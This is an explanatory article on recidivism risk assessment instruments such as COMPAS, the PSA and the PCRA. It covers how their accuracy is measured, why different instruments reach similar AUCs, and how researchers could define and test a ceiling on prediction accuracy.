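# How predictable is reoffending? Why recidivism prediction systems reach similar accuracy, and how to test whether they have hit a ceiling

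## What recidivism prediction systems forecast and how their accuracy is measured

Recidivism is reoffending after an arrest, a sentence or a release from prison. Courts, parole boards, prisons and probation services, especially in the United States, estimate its likelihood with risk assessment instruments, which are questionnaires, checklists or statistical models that turn facts about a person into a score. Authorities don't learn of every offence, so in practice the instruments predict officially recorded events, nearly always a new arrest, a new conviction or a return to prison within a fixed period.

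American agencies were using statistical risk instruments for people under supervision as early as 1923, according to *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018), by the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, and in 1982 researchers found more than two dozen of them in the federal probation system alone. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most instruments now in service still rely on classical statistics. They found only one working system that used advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole.

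At a bail hearing, the system forecasts whether the defendant will return to court and whether police will arrest them again before the case ends. Some states also let judges consider a score at sentencing. Pennsylvania does, provided that the sentence stays within the guidelines (Chouldechova, 2016, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*). Parole boards consult scores before they release a prisoner, and probation officers use them to decide how closely to supervise someone and what treatment to offer. A high score at bail or sentencing may lead a judge to lock someone up, while in federal probation it directs more services to them.

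### Five instruments

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is probably the instrument that researchers have argued over most. Northpointe, now Equivant, developed it in 1998 and sells it to courts and corrections agencies. According to Equivant's *Solutions* page, staff gather the information from interviews, official records and a questionnaire that the person being assessed fills in. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* (Räz, 2022), which compares COMPAS with a Swiss instrument, gives the number of questions as 137. They include whether the person's parents ever went to jail and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs.

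The exact COMPAS formula is a trade secret, but Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) outlines it. COMPAS has two main scales, one for any new offence and one for violence. The violence scale is a weighted sum of five items: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work or schooling. Age has a large effect on the score. In Northpointe's example, a 51-year-old man with five past arrests for violent or weapons offences, the first at age 33, scores 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would score 8.

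Those numbers are deciles, which rank a person against a reference group of other offenders, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

COMPAS's designers took an older product, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), as their starting point. Multi-Health Systems publishes the LSI-R, and corrections agencies around the world use it for sentencing and probation. An assessor works through 54 items in ten areas of life, such as criminal history, education and work, companions, alcohol and drugs, housing and attitudes. The total is the number of items that count against the person, from 0 to 54.

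The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is much simpler. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it for bail decisions and provides it for free. Its designers used about 750,000 cases, and its scoring rules are public, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the group that supports its users. Staff need only court records, not an interview. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine factors, which cover age, the current charge, pending charges, past convictions, past failures to appear in court and past sentences to incarceration. From these, staff calculate separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide.

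Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts began building in 2009, partly because commercial products were expensive and based on data from outside the federal system. Version 2.0 has 25 scored items on criminal history, education and work, substance abuse, social ties, attitudes and violence. Another 38 items guide treatment but don't affect the risk level. The instrument assigns each person to one of four risk categories: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. In the samples the designers used, at least 85% of people were rated low or low/moderate.

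Static-99 has the narrowest purpose of the five. The psychologists R. Karl Hanson and David Thornton designed it for adult men who have committed sexual offences. Its ten items, on age, relationships, past offences and victims, add up to a score from 0 to 12. The name refers to static factors, such as criminal history, which treatment cannot alter. The LSI-R, COMPAS and the PCRA also include dynamic factors, such as current drug use, which can change.

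### How a validation study works

Researchers test an instrument's predictions with a validation study, which compares the scores people have already received with their later police or court records. The researchers either wait for the follow-up period to pass or use one that already has. It usually lasts one to three years. Northpointe's designers used two years for COMPAS, and the U.S. Department of Justice checks PATTERN, its instrument for federal prisoners, at one, two and three years. Some studies follow people for longer. U.S. Courts researchers looked for a first arrest for a non-minor offence within five years among 242,825 people on federal supervision.

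*Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) began with 20,326 cases from June 2018 to the end of 2021 and could use 4,570 of them. Of the rest, 8,320 were still open. In another 2,956, the judge had set bail, and the records did not show whether the defendant had paid it and been released. The study also excluded people held without bail, since someone in jail cannot miss a hearing or commit a new offence in the community. The remaining defendants had been released on a promise to return.

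In 37.1% of those cases the defendant had a new arrest before the case ended. The rate rose with the score, and was 13.6%, 25.2%, 30.9%, 39.4%, 48.8% and 49.7% at scores of 1 through 6. So the PSA separated people by risk, although the rates at the top two scores were nearly the same, and even at a score of 6 about half had no new arrest.

This result is somewhat uncertain because the records were incomplete. They held no release dates, so the researchers could not adjust for how long each person had been free. County staff recorded only each defendant's first violation, so someone who missed a hearing and was later arrested was counted as arrest-free. The sample also excludes everyone a judge kept in jail, so, as in every study of this design, how those people would have behaved if released is unknown. Zottola and colleagues argue that each jurisdiction should run its own validation, even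 if the instrument has done well elsewhere, because record-keeping, policing and release policy vary.

### Measuring accuracy

Researchers measure how well risk scores match outcomes in several ways, which can give conflicting results. To see how each one works, suppose an instrument gives five people a 20% risk of a new arrest within two years and another five a 60% risk. Two years later, one person in the first group and three in the second have been arrested again.

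The base rate is the share of the whole group with a new arrest, here four out of ten, or 40%. It depends on which outcome is counted as well as on who is in the group. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained and published. The two-year base rate there was 48% for any new arrest and 11% for an arrest for a violent crime.

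Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. Calculating it requires choosing a cutoff that turns each estimated risk into a yes or no. With a cutoff of 50%, the instrument in the example predicts "no" for the first five people and is right about four of them. It predicts "yes" for the other five and is right about three, so its accuracy is 70%. Predicting "no" for everyone would have been 60% accurate.

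Predicting "no" for everyone becomes more accurate as reoffending becomes rarer. At a base rate of 11%, 110 people in every thousand have a new arrest, so this rule is right 890 times, or 89% of the time, without distinguishing between any two people. When Lin and colleagues tested COMPAS and their own statistical model on violent arrests in Broward County, both were also 89% accurate. They may still be useful, because hardly anyone's risk of a violent arrest exceeds 50%. Even a good model will therefore predict "no" almost every time, and accuracy does not measure how well it ranks people by risk. Moving the cutoff away from 50% changes the result, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that where to put it is a question of values, such as how many people a court may wrongly detain to prevent one offence, and cannot be settled with data.

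For this reason most researchers report the AUC, or area under the curve, which needs no cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(score of reoffender > score of non-reoffender) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

In the example there are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The person with the new arrest has the higher score in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the person without one has the higher score in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. A coin toss would get 0.5, as would forecasting "no" for everyone, and a perfect ranking would get 1. The AUC describes how often the instrument orders a pair correctly, not the share of people who receive a correct forecast.

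Whether 0.71 counts as good depends partly on whose labels are used, so the number is more useful than the label. On the benchmarks that Zottola and colleagues use, 0.71 is "excellent", and the PSA's 0.63 for new arrests in Pennington County is "fair". Northpointe calls anything from 0.70 to 0.75 "moderate to strong", while the Administrative Office reserves "large" for 0.75 and above. For comparison, the Administrative Office notes that the standard risk factors for heart attack, such as smoking, high cholesterol and high blood pressure, together reach 0.74 to 0.77.

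The AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. The ten-person instrument is perfectly calibrated, since one in five people in the 20% group and three in five in the 60% group had a new arrest. If it had given the two groups risks of 2% and 6%, the AUC would still be 0.71 because the order would be the same, but the instrument would have predicted a total of 0.4 arrests when there were four.

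New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) studied COMPAS among people on probation and found that expected and actual rearrest rates matched closely. Of those rated low-risk, 16.9% were arrested again, compared with 32.7% of those rated medium-risk and 53.8% of those rated high-risk. Chouldechova found that in Broward County, black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended at about the same rate. More validation studies should include checks like these. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that very few report any measure of calibration.

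Even a perfectly calibrated score predicts only what share of a group will reoffend. The PCRA's predecessor scored people from 0 to 9, and a 4 corresponded to a risk of about 40%. Its developers warned officers that the score could not show whether a particular person with a 4 would be among the 40% who reoffend or the 60% who do not.

The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one figure. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a new arrest and 0 otherwise:

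Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, the person at 20% who had a new arrest adds 0.8² = 0.64, and the four at 20% without one add 0.2² = 0.04 each. The three at 60% with a new arrest add 0.4² = 0.16 each, and the two without one add 0.6² = 0.36 each. The sum is 2.0, and dividing by ten gives 0.20. The benchmark is the score for predicting the base rate for everyone, which always equals the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. At a base rate of 11% the benchmark is about 0.10, so Brier scores from places with different base rates are not comparable. A score of 0.12 would be excellent in the ten-person example, but for violent arrests in Broward County it would be worse than predicting the base rate for everyone.

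| Forecasts for the ten people | Accuracy (50% cutoff) | AUC | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for five, 60% for five | 70% | 0.71 | Yes | 0.20 |
| 40% for all ten | 60% | 0.50 | Yes | 0.24 |
| 2% for five, 6% for five | 60% | 0.71 | No | 0.36 |

### Why do such different systems score alike?

Nearly everyone reports the AUC, so the instruments can be compared, and their scores are closer than one would expect. COMPAS is a commercial product with a secret formula and 137 questions, while the PSA is free, public, and uses nine facts from court files. Yet in one systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, six pretrial instruments, including these two, had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. One explanation is that reoffending is partly a matter of chance, so even someone who knew every relevant fact on the day of the prediction would often be wrong. Another is that the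 data are inadequate, because the instruments may all lack the same important facts or because researchers may be testing them against arrests, which are an imperfect measure of offending. Either explanation would leave irreducible error, meaning error that no model can remove while its inputs and recorded outcome stay the same, so a plateau in the AUC cannot by itself show which is right. The difference matters to anyone considering paying for a better system, because new data could raise the AUC if the data are the problem but would do little if chance is.

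## Checking that different systems reach similar accuracy

Most published AUCs come from separate studies. One team followed parolees for two years and counted any arrest, while another followed released prisoners for ten years and counted only violence. Differences like these can make equally good instruments score 0.62 and 0.70, or unequal ones both score 0.68. So it is worth checking that the instruments perform alike before asking why.

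### What the systematic reviews found

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) searched for validation studies of 11 instruments that courts commonly use at sentencing. It found 36, which together followed 597,665 people. The main analysis kept only studies that had more than 500 people and none of the instrument's designers among the authors. AUCs in the remaining 16 studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

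These AUCs range widely, from not much better than a coin toss to the level that the Administrative Office calls "large", but much of the variation is between studies of the same instrument. Six of the 16 studies tested the LSI-R, and their AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69.

Pooling the studies of each instrument gave 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60–0.68) for the LSI-R, 0.66 (0.60–0.73) for Static-99 and 0.62 (0.53–0.70) for the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), a personality measure that psychologists also use to predict offending. The intervals show roughly how far off each figure could be because of who happened to be sampled. They overlap too much to tell whether any of the three instruments is more accurate than the others.

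The PCRA is the exception, at 0.73 with an interval of 0.73–0.74. Fazel and colleagues decline to call it better because only two studies qualified. The interval is too narrow for sampling error to be the problem, but everyone in those studies was under federal supervision, so the PCRA's higher figure could mean either that it is a better instrument or that this population is easier to rank.

The reviewers rated 14 of the 16 studies at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in method could have distorted the results. In ten studies, researchers usually had only one state's records, so they would have missed new offences by anyone who moved away. Eight had problems in the analysis, such as too few reoffenders or participants left out of the final count. The reviewers used a checklist written for medical research and concede that it may be too strict for crime data. Even so, differences in the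 second decimal place of these AUCs are weak evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

The range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six instruments used in bail decisions comes from *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021). It is narrower than the range for sentencing, but it is based on only 11 studies.

An older review, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* by Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), sorted instruments by what they were designed to predict. It covered 73 samples from 13 countries, with 24,847 people followed for about four years on average. Instruments for any offending did somewhat worse than the specialised ones. Their median AUC was 0.66 (interquartile range 0.58 to 0.67), compared with 0.72 (0.68 to 0.78) for violence and 0.74 (0.66 to 0.77) for sexual offending.

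The more recent figures for sexual offending are lower, probably in part because the 2022 review excluded small studies and studies by the tools' own designers. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) also pooled only independent studies, in this case of people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. The AUCs for violent reoffending were 0.64 for Static-99 and 0.69 for both of the best-known violence instruments, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a formula with 12 items, and the HCR-20, a list of 20 factors that clinicians score before making their own judgment. The ten HCR-20 items about a person's history reached 0.72 on their own, so the other ten, on current mental state and future plans, seem to have added nothing.

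### Do commercial instruments do better than public ones?

Different systems don't appear to reach similar accuracy. *Assessing Risk Among Correctional Community Probation Populations* (Haarsma, Davenport and colleagues, 2020) compiled median AUCs for 17 instruments from earlier reviews, and they ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. The table compares the medians for five well-known instruments with the pooled values from the 2022 sentencing review.

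| Instrument | Provider | Median AUC (Haarsma and colleagues) | Large independent studies in the 2022 review | Pooled AUC in those studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Commercial | 0.67 | 1 | Too few to pool |
| LSI-R | Commercial | 0.64 | 6 | 0.64 |
| PSA | Philanthropy, free | 0.66 | Not covered | Not covered |
| PCRA | U.S. federal courts | 0.71 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Static-99 | Canadian government | 0.70 | 4 | 0.66 |

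Of the two commercial products in the table, COMPAS ranks in the middle by median AUC and the LSI-R ranks last. COMPAS is famous, but Fazel and colleagues' 2022 review includes only three studies of it. One was a large independent study that followed 25,009 parolees for two years, another was independent but had only 276 men, and COMPAS's developers wrote the third. None of the three used the Broward County scores, which researchers have reanalysed many times. For two public systems, England's OASys and Ohio's ORAS, the reviewers found no validation by anyone other than the developers.

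These results concern only how well the systems rank people by risk. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99. In one, the instrument predicted 1.9 times as many new sexual offences as the records showed, so an agency that took its percentages literally would have greatly overestimated recorded reoffending, whatever the instrument's AUC.

### What makes two AUCs comparable

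A fair comparison scores the same people on both instruments, counts the same events as reoffending over the same period, and reports a confidence interval for each AUC. Published studies often do none of these things. *Measurement of Predictive Validity in Violence Risk Assessment Studies* (Singh, Desmarais and Van Dorn, 2013) reviewed 47 studies that reported an AUC and found that even their definitions of it were inconsistent.

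Studies define reoffending in very different ways. Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning models and found that about half set no time limit on reoffending, while the rest used two to five years. Four predicted violence, and each defined it differently. One counted only homicide and assault, while another added threats and some property crimes. Even a single instrument's accuracy can depend on the outcome it predicts. The PCRA's AUC is 0.63 for sexual reoffending and at least 0.70 for other kinds. The follow-up period matters too. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, warn against testing a bail instrument on arrests made after the case has closed, because the instrument forecasts behaviour only up to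 that point.

**Filtered samples.** Validation studies follow only people whom a judge or parole board has released, and that selection can change the AUC even when the instrument stays the same. Suppose an instrument rates 400 of 1,000 defendants low risk, 400 medium and 200 high, and that 20%, 40% and 70% of these groups, respectively, would be arrested again if released. If judges release everyone, the AUC is 0.70.

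Now suppose judges detain 150 of the 200 high-risk defendants. The instrument and the arrest rate at each risk level stay the same, but the AUC among the 850 people released is 0.65. If judges detain all 200, it is 0.62. The high-risk defendants were the easiest for the instrument to tell apart from the rest, so without them a larger share of the comparisons are between people at the same or similar risk levels.

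Filtering can also raise the AUC. If a study included only the low-risk and high-risk defendants, the AUC would be 0.74, because it would leave out the ambiguous middle group. Fazel and colleagues saw a similar effect in their 2012 review. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that an instrument flagged someone who reoffended, divided by the odds that it flagged someone who did not. For violence instruments, the ratio was 6.1 when the reviewers included everyone and 16.8 when they excluded people at moderate risk.

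An instrument in daily use may look less accurate than it is. If judges act on its scores and detain the people it rates highest, those people drop out of the data later used to test it. A rival instrument that judges didn't consult loses fewer of its own highest-rated people. The PSA's 0.63 in Pennington County could be too low for this reason, though how much too low is unknown. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi criticise validation studies for paying too little attention to how outcomes are observed.

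*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared 12 samples from studies by an instrument's own designers with samples from independent studies. The diagnostic odds ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. These correspond to AUCs of about 0.76 and 0.67 under a standard conversion that assumes scores follow a bell-like curve in each group. That gap is larger than the gap between most instruments.

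Bias may not explain all of this difference. Designers may train their assessors better, and they may test an instrument on the kind of people they built it for. Three-quarters of the designers' samples had violence as the outcome, compared with 42% of the independent ones. When Singh and colleagues adjusted for type of offence, ethnic make-up and age, the effect of authorship was only borderline significant (p = 0.08), and when they counted moderate-risk people as low-risk they found no clear effect. Designers may also leave disappointing results unpublished. None of the 25 studies by an instrument's designers or translators declared the interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked for such declarations.

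The problem can also affect reviewers. In the 2022 review, Fazel and colleagues contrast the usual instruments with "better quality tools" such as OxRec, which reached 0.76. Fazel led the team that built OxRec, and the 0.76 comes from that team's paper. The review's own rule would have excluded that result from the main analysis.

Small studies measure accuracy imprecisely. If an instrument has an AUC of 0.70 in a study of 200 people, 20 of whom reoffend, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.83, which is wider than the whole range in the sentencing review. With 500 people and 100 reoffenders, the interval is 0.64 to 0.76. This is why methodologists ask for at least 100 reoffenders. In the sentencing review, small studies of Static-99 typically had higher AUCs than large ones, a common pattern when small studies with poor results go unreported.

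**Base rates.** The AUC does not depend directly on how common reoffending is. This makes it convenient for comparing places, but places with the same AUC can still differ in ways that matter in court. Suppose an instrument flags 60% of the people who go on to reoffend and 30% of those who do not. Where 40% of people reoffend, 57% of those it flags will do so, a share called the positive predictive value. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin put violent arrests before trial at 1% to 3% of released defendants. If the instrument were equally accurate at predicting those arrests, then at a rate of 2%, only 4% of the people it flagged would have one.

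In the 2012 review, ranking the instruments by AUC gives the reverse of the order obtained by ranking them by the share of flagged people (those rated moderate or high risk) who reoffended. Instruments for sexual offending had the highest median AUC, at 0.74, but only 23% of the people they flagged went on to commit a sexual offence. Instruments for any offending had the lowest, at 0.66, and 52% of the people they flagged reoffended. The gap between 23% and 52% comes partly from base rates (the median was 17% for sexual offending and 28% for any offending) and partly from how many people each kind of instrument flags.

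### Instruments tested on the same people

The best way around these problems is to score the same people on several instruments. *The efficacy of violence prediction* (Yang, Wong and Coid, 2010) covers 28 reports in which researchers did this. Within each report, each person's outcome and follow-up were the same for every instrument, so the quirks of the sample affected all of them. The nine instruments included the PCL-R, the LSI-R, the VRAG, the HCR-20 and the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), which British probation services use.

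All nine instruments predicted violence about equally well, and Yang and colleagues called them "essentially interchangeable". The instruments' AUCs fell between 0.65 and 0.71, according to *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* by Skeem and Monahan (2011). That range of 0.06 is narrower than the 0.17 range for the VRAG alone across the four studies that Ogonah and colleagues pooled, so one instrument's accuracy can vary more between studies than accuracy varies between instruments. Yang and colleagues traced about 85% of the variation between studies to features such as participants' age and sex, the length of follow-up and the type of violence counted.

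They also attributed about a quarter of the total variance to differences between tools, but those tools included parts of instruments as well as whole ones. One part, Factor 1 of the PCL-R, predicted men's violence no better than chance. It covers traits such as superficial charm and lack of empathy. The PCL-R's predictive power came from its other half, which covers things like impulsivity and a record of delinquency.

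Wong developed one of the nine instruments, the Violence Risk Scale, which is a reason for caution, although a biased designer would presumably not have reported a nine-way tie. All of the evidence concerns violence, mostly in Britain and Canada, so it does not directly cover bail instruments such as the PSA. Instruments with equal AUCs can also disagree about individuals, because they can make the same number of ranking errors about different people.

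*A Coffee Can, factor analysis, and prediction of antisocial behavior* (Kroner, Mills and Reddon, 2005) describes an experiment that may help explain why the instruments reach similar accuracy. The researchers printed the items from the PCL-R, the LSI-R, the VRAG and the Canadian General Statistical Information on Recidivism scale (GSIR) on strips of paper, shook the strips in a coffee can and drew items at random to make four new instruments. According to Skeem and Monahan, these predicted both violent and non-violent offences as well as the originals did.

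So the theories behind the four instruments, and their designers' careful grouping of the items, made no measurable difference to accuracy. Statistical analysis of the items pointed to four overlapping themes: criminal history, an irresponsible lifestyle, psychopathy and criminal attitudes, and problems with drugs or alcohol. Any reasonably large handful of items will cover most of these themes.

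A little arithmetic shows why adding more strips would not help much either. Suppose every item has a correlation of v with reoffending and a correlation of c with every other item. A score that adds up n items then has this correlation with reoffending:

r = v√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

Suppose each item has a correlation of v = 0.15 with reoffending and c = 0.2 with every other item, which are invented but modest values. The total score's correlation with reoffending, r, is then 0.28 with nine items and 0.32 with 54, and it cannot pass v/√c, or about 0.34, however many items the designers add. If half the group reoffends and scores follow a bell curve, those three correlations correspond to AUCs of about 0.66, 0.69 and 0.69. A 54-item interview would therefore beat a nine-item form by only about 0.03 in AUC, because most answers after the first nine repeat what the assessor already knows. To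 do much better, an instrument needs items that predict reoffending more strongly or overlap less with each other.

However, Kroner and colleagues took all their items from instruments whose designers had already chosen items associated with offending. Their experiment shows that it hardly matters how one combines those items, but it can't show whether other items would predict better.

### Possible reasons for the similarity

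The explanation with the most direct support is that the systems share inputs. Haarsma and colleagues argue that the common instruments use essentially the same facts, mostly from interviews, questionnaires and criminal records, and that designers need different facts to improve accuracy. They had a stake in this argument because they were introducing a competing instrument, which measures traits such as impulsivity and risk-taking with games on a tablet. It scored 0.70 among 730 people on probation in Houston, no better than the instruments it was meant to surpass.

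The instruments are also usually tested against the same outcome, reoffending in official records. Of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, 47 used these records and three used reports from the patients or people who knew them. If police miss many offences, every instrument will seem wrong when it correctly predicts reoffending by people who were not caught, and all of their AUCs will be lower.

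Another candidate is simple scoring. Most instruments add up points, and the PSA's designers rounded its weights to whole numbers to make it easier to use. A more flexible model might find patterns that addition misses, such as a factor that matters only for young people. The machine-learning studies that Verrey and colleagues reviewed report higher AUCs, from 0.69 to 0.82. But they differ in population, outcome and follow-up, so they are no more comparable than the studies of older instruments, and many of the teams were testing models they had built themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi judge the evidence for machine learning to be mixed, and suggest that such models gain little because the inputs are few and simple. The 2021 US forecasting competition is a much cleaner test because all the entrants worked from the same data.

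The remaining possible explanation is inherent randomness. Yang and colleagues leaned towards a similar explanation. In passages quoted in *Metaanalysis debunks psychopathy-violence link* (2010), a post on a forensic psychology blog, they reason that violence depends on the situation as well as the person, and that an assessor cannot know which situations someone will meet after release. They add that violence is hard to predict even inside an institution, where the assessor knows much more about the surroundings.

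Arguments like these led to the idea of a "glass ceiling" on violence prediction. In 2011 Skeem and Monahan raised it only as a possibility, writing that the field "may be reaching a point of diminishing returns" and would do better to work on preventing violence. Other researchers have since treated it as established. *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth*, a study of young people in acute institutions, says that violence risk assessments will at best have "acceptable" accuracy, which on its scale means an AUC below 0.80.

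The similar accuracy of the nine instruments, about 0.70, does not establish a limit near there. If they had reached it independently, their agreement would be a good reason to suspect one. But the coffee-can experiment suggests that they are closer to nine versions of one instrument, so we would expect them to agree whether or not a better instrument is possible.

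## What a ceiling is and how to calculate it for a fixed set of inputs

Showing that prediction has reached a ceiling requires a definition of the ceiling and evidence beyond agreement between instruments. The accuracy ceiling is the best score that any model could reach for a stated outcome, set of inputs, population and time horizon. A claim about a ceiling is hard to test if it omits any of these four. For example, it might be true that no model can exceed an AUC of 0.75 when predicting new arrests within two years among one state's probationers from court records alone, but false if the model also has their employment history.

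### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split prediction error into two parts. They studied forecasts of American 15-year-olds' school grades, but the mathematics applies to any forecast. They call people "observationally identical" if they have the same value on every input. A model must give such people the same prediction. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the group's average outcome, which for recidivism is the share of the group that reoffends. A prediction can therefore be wrong because the person's outcome differs from the group's average, or because the model's estimate of that average is wrong.

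In symbols, with Y for the outcome, X for the inputs and f(X) for the model's prediction:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The left side is the expected squared error, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the expected Brier score. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variance in outcomes among people with identical inputs, which is r(1 − r) for a group in which a share r reoffends. The second term is learning error, the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the group's true rate.

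The ten-person instrument from the first section gave five people a 20% risk and five a 60% risk. If those are the true rates for everyone with the same inputs, learning error is zero and irreducible error is the average of 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.20. If the instrument had given the second five a 40% risk, it would have been off by 0.2 for half the people. That would add 0.2² × ½ = 0.02 of learning error and make the Brier score 0.22. A better algorithm could remove the 0.02, but only new facts about the people could reduce the 0.20.

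The 2023 preprint, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, sets out which parts of a forecasting task affect each error. For recidivism, that works out as follows:

| What changes | Example | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Counting convictions instead of arrests | Can change | Can change |
| Inputs | Adding employment records | Can change | Can change |
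| Number of training cases | 50,000 past cases instead of 5,000 | Stays the same | Can change |
| Learning approach | Machine learning instead of adding up points | Stays the same | Can change |

Adding inputs can reduce one of the two errors while increasing the other. It lowers irreducible error or leaves it unchanged, since people who used to look identical may now look different. But each added input also multiplies the number of distinct records a model has to learn about. The researchers who tried to forecast grades had 12,942 inputs for each child but only 2,121 children to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 inputs and allowed only pairwise interactions, a linear model would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate. The best forecast had only 19% less squared error than predicting the average grade for everyone.

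This may partly explain why long questionnaires do not beat short forms. The PSA's designers had about 750,000 cases and ended up with nine inputs, so its learning error is presumably small. An instrument with 137 questions and a few thousand training cases could have a higher ceiling but fall further short of it, leaving the two with similar AUCs.

A new input lowers irreducible error only on average, and it can make particular people harder to predict. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring the uncertainty of machine-learning models, gives an example from property sales. A model may estimate from its existing inputs that a home has almost no chance of selling. Adding the fact that the home is a Park Avenue penthouse may move the estimate close to 50%. Similarly, someone in a group with a 5% reoffending rate may have a history that raises their estimate to 50%.

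More cases do not always reduce learning error either. Machine-learning researchers often call the error that more data removes "epistemic" and the error that remains "aleatoric". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that this leaves out a third kind, which no amount of data from the usual source can remove but data from elsewhere can. For example, if a county's bail judges always detain defendants with a certain record, researchers need data from a county that releases such defendants to learn how they behave after release.

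### Why "irreducible" depends on the information available

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that an outcome is hard to predict only relative to a given set of information, so they object to reading "irreducible error" as a fact about human behaviour. A large irreducible error does not show that the outcome is random, because a model with other information might predict it well.

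They propose a longer decomposition. Let x and y be a person's true circumstances and true outcome, and x′ and y′ what the records hold. Let f be the model, trained on whichever outcome stands after the bar, and f* the true rule that links circumstances to outcomes. Then:

y = f(x′ | y′) + [f*(x) − f(x | y)] + [f(x | y) − f(x | y′)] + [f(x | y′) − f(x′ | y′)] + ε

The first term is the current prediction. The three brackets are what researchers would gain from a better model, a better-recorded outcome and better inputs. In recidivism research, the second bracket covers the difference between offending and arrest. The last term, ε, is inherent randomness, the error that would remain even if someone knew every relevant fact at the time of the prediction.

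The terms between the first and the last cancel out, leaving y = f*(x) + ε, so the equation is true by construction. It shows where improvement could come from but gives no numbers. We can't observe x in full or write down f*, so we can't check that the three brackets are zero. Yan and Rahal conclude that inherent randomness cannot be measured, and that researchers cannot know whether they have reached the practical limit. They note that epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work, have only recently become practical to collect. A ceiling calculated before then would have left them out.

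Yan and Rahal and Lundberg and colleagues both say that irreducible error is fixed by the task and falls only if the task changes. They differ mostly in what a reader will take the word "irreducible" to mean. Yan and Rahal add that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future". That is possible, but their argument supports this no more than the opposite view, since a quantity that nobody can measure may be large or small.

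Their argument also allows for a narrower kind of ceiling, the best possible score for one fixed set of inputs. Researchers can estimate it with enough cases, and it is often what an agency needs to know. A judge setting bail, for example, has to decide from the facts already in the file.

Researchers can sometimes estimate part of the inherent randomness in an outcome if they understand the random process behind it. In *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The study scored models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. The best models scored 0.59 using population registers and 0.76 using a survey. The researchers then simulated the known randomness in conception and pregnancy,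 and estimated that even an ideal model would score about 0.88 to 0.96 on the registers and 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey.

That calculation covers only biological chance. Other kinds of chance, such as whether a couple stay together, would lower the ceiling further, and the study could not determine how much of the gap below its ceiling they caused. Even this partial calculation is missing for recidivism, because no one has a model of arrest comparable to the biological model of conception.

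### Why a ceiling is easier to refute than to prove

Suppose researchers claim that no model can predict new arrests among a county's probationers with an AUC above 0.72. A single model that scores 0.80 on the same people would refute the claim, but a hundred models that stop at 0.72 would not prove it, because the next one might use information that the others did not.

If the better model used the same inputs as the others, then the others had learning error and 0.72 was not the ceiling for those inputs. If it used a new input, 0.72 may still be the ceiling for the old ones, and its result refutes only the broader claim that reoffending can't be predicted more accurately than that with any inputs.

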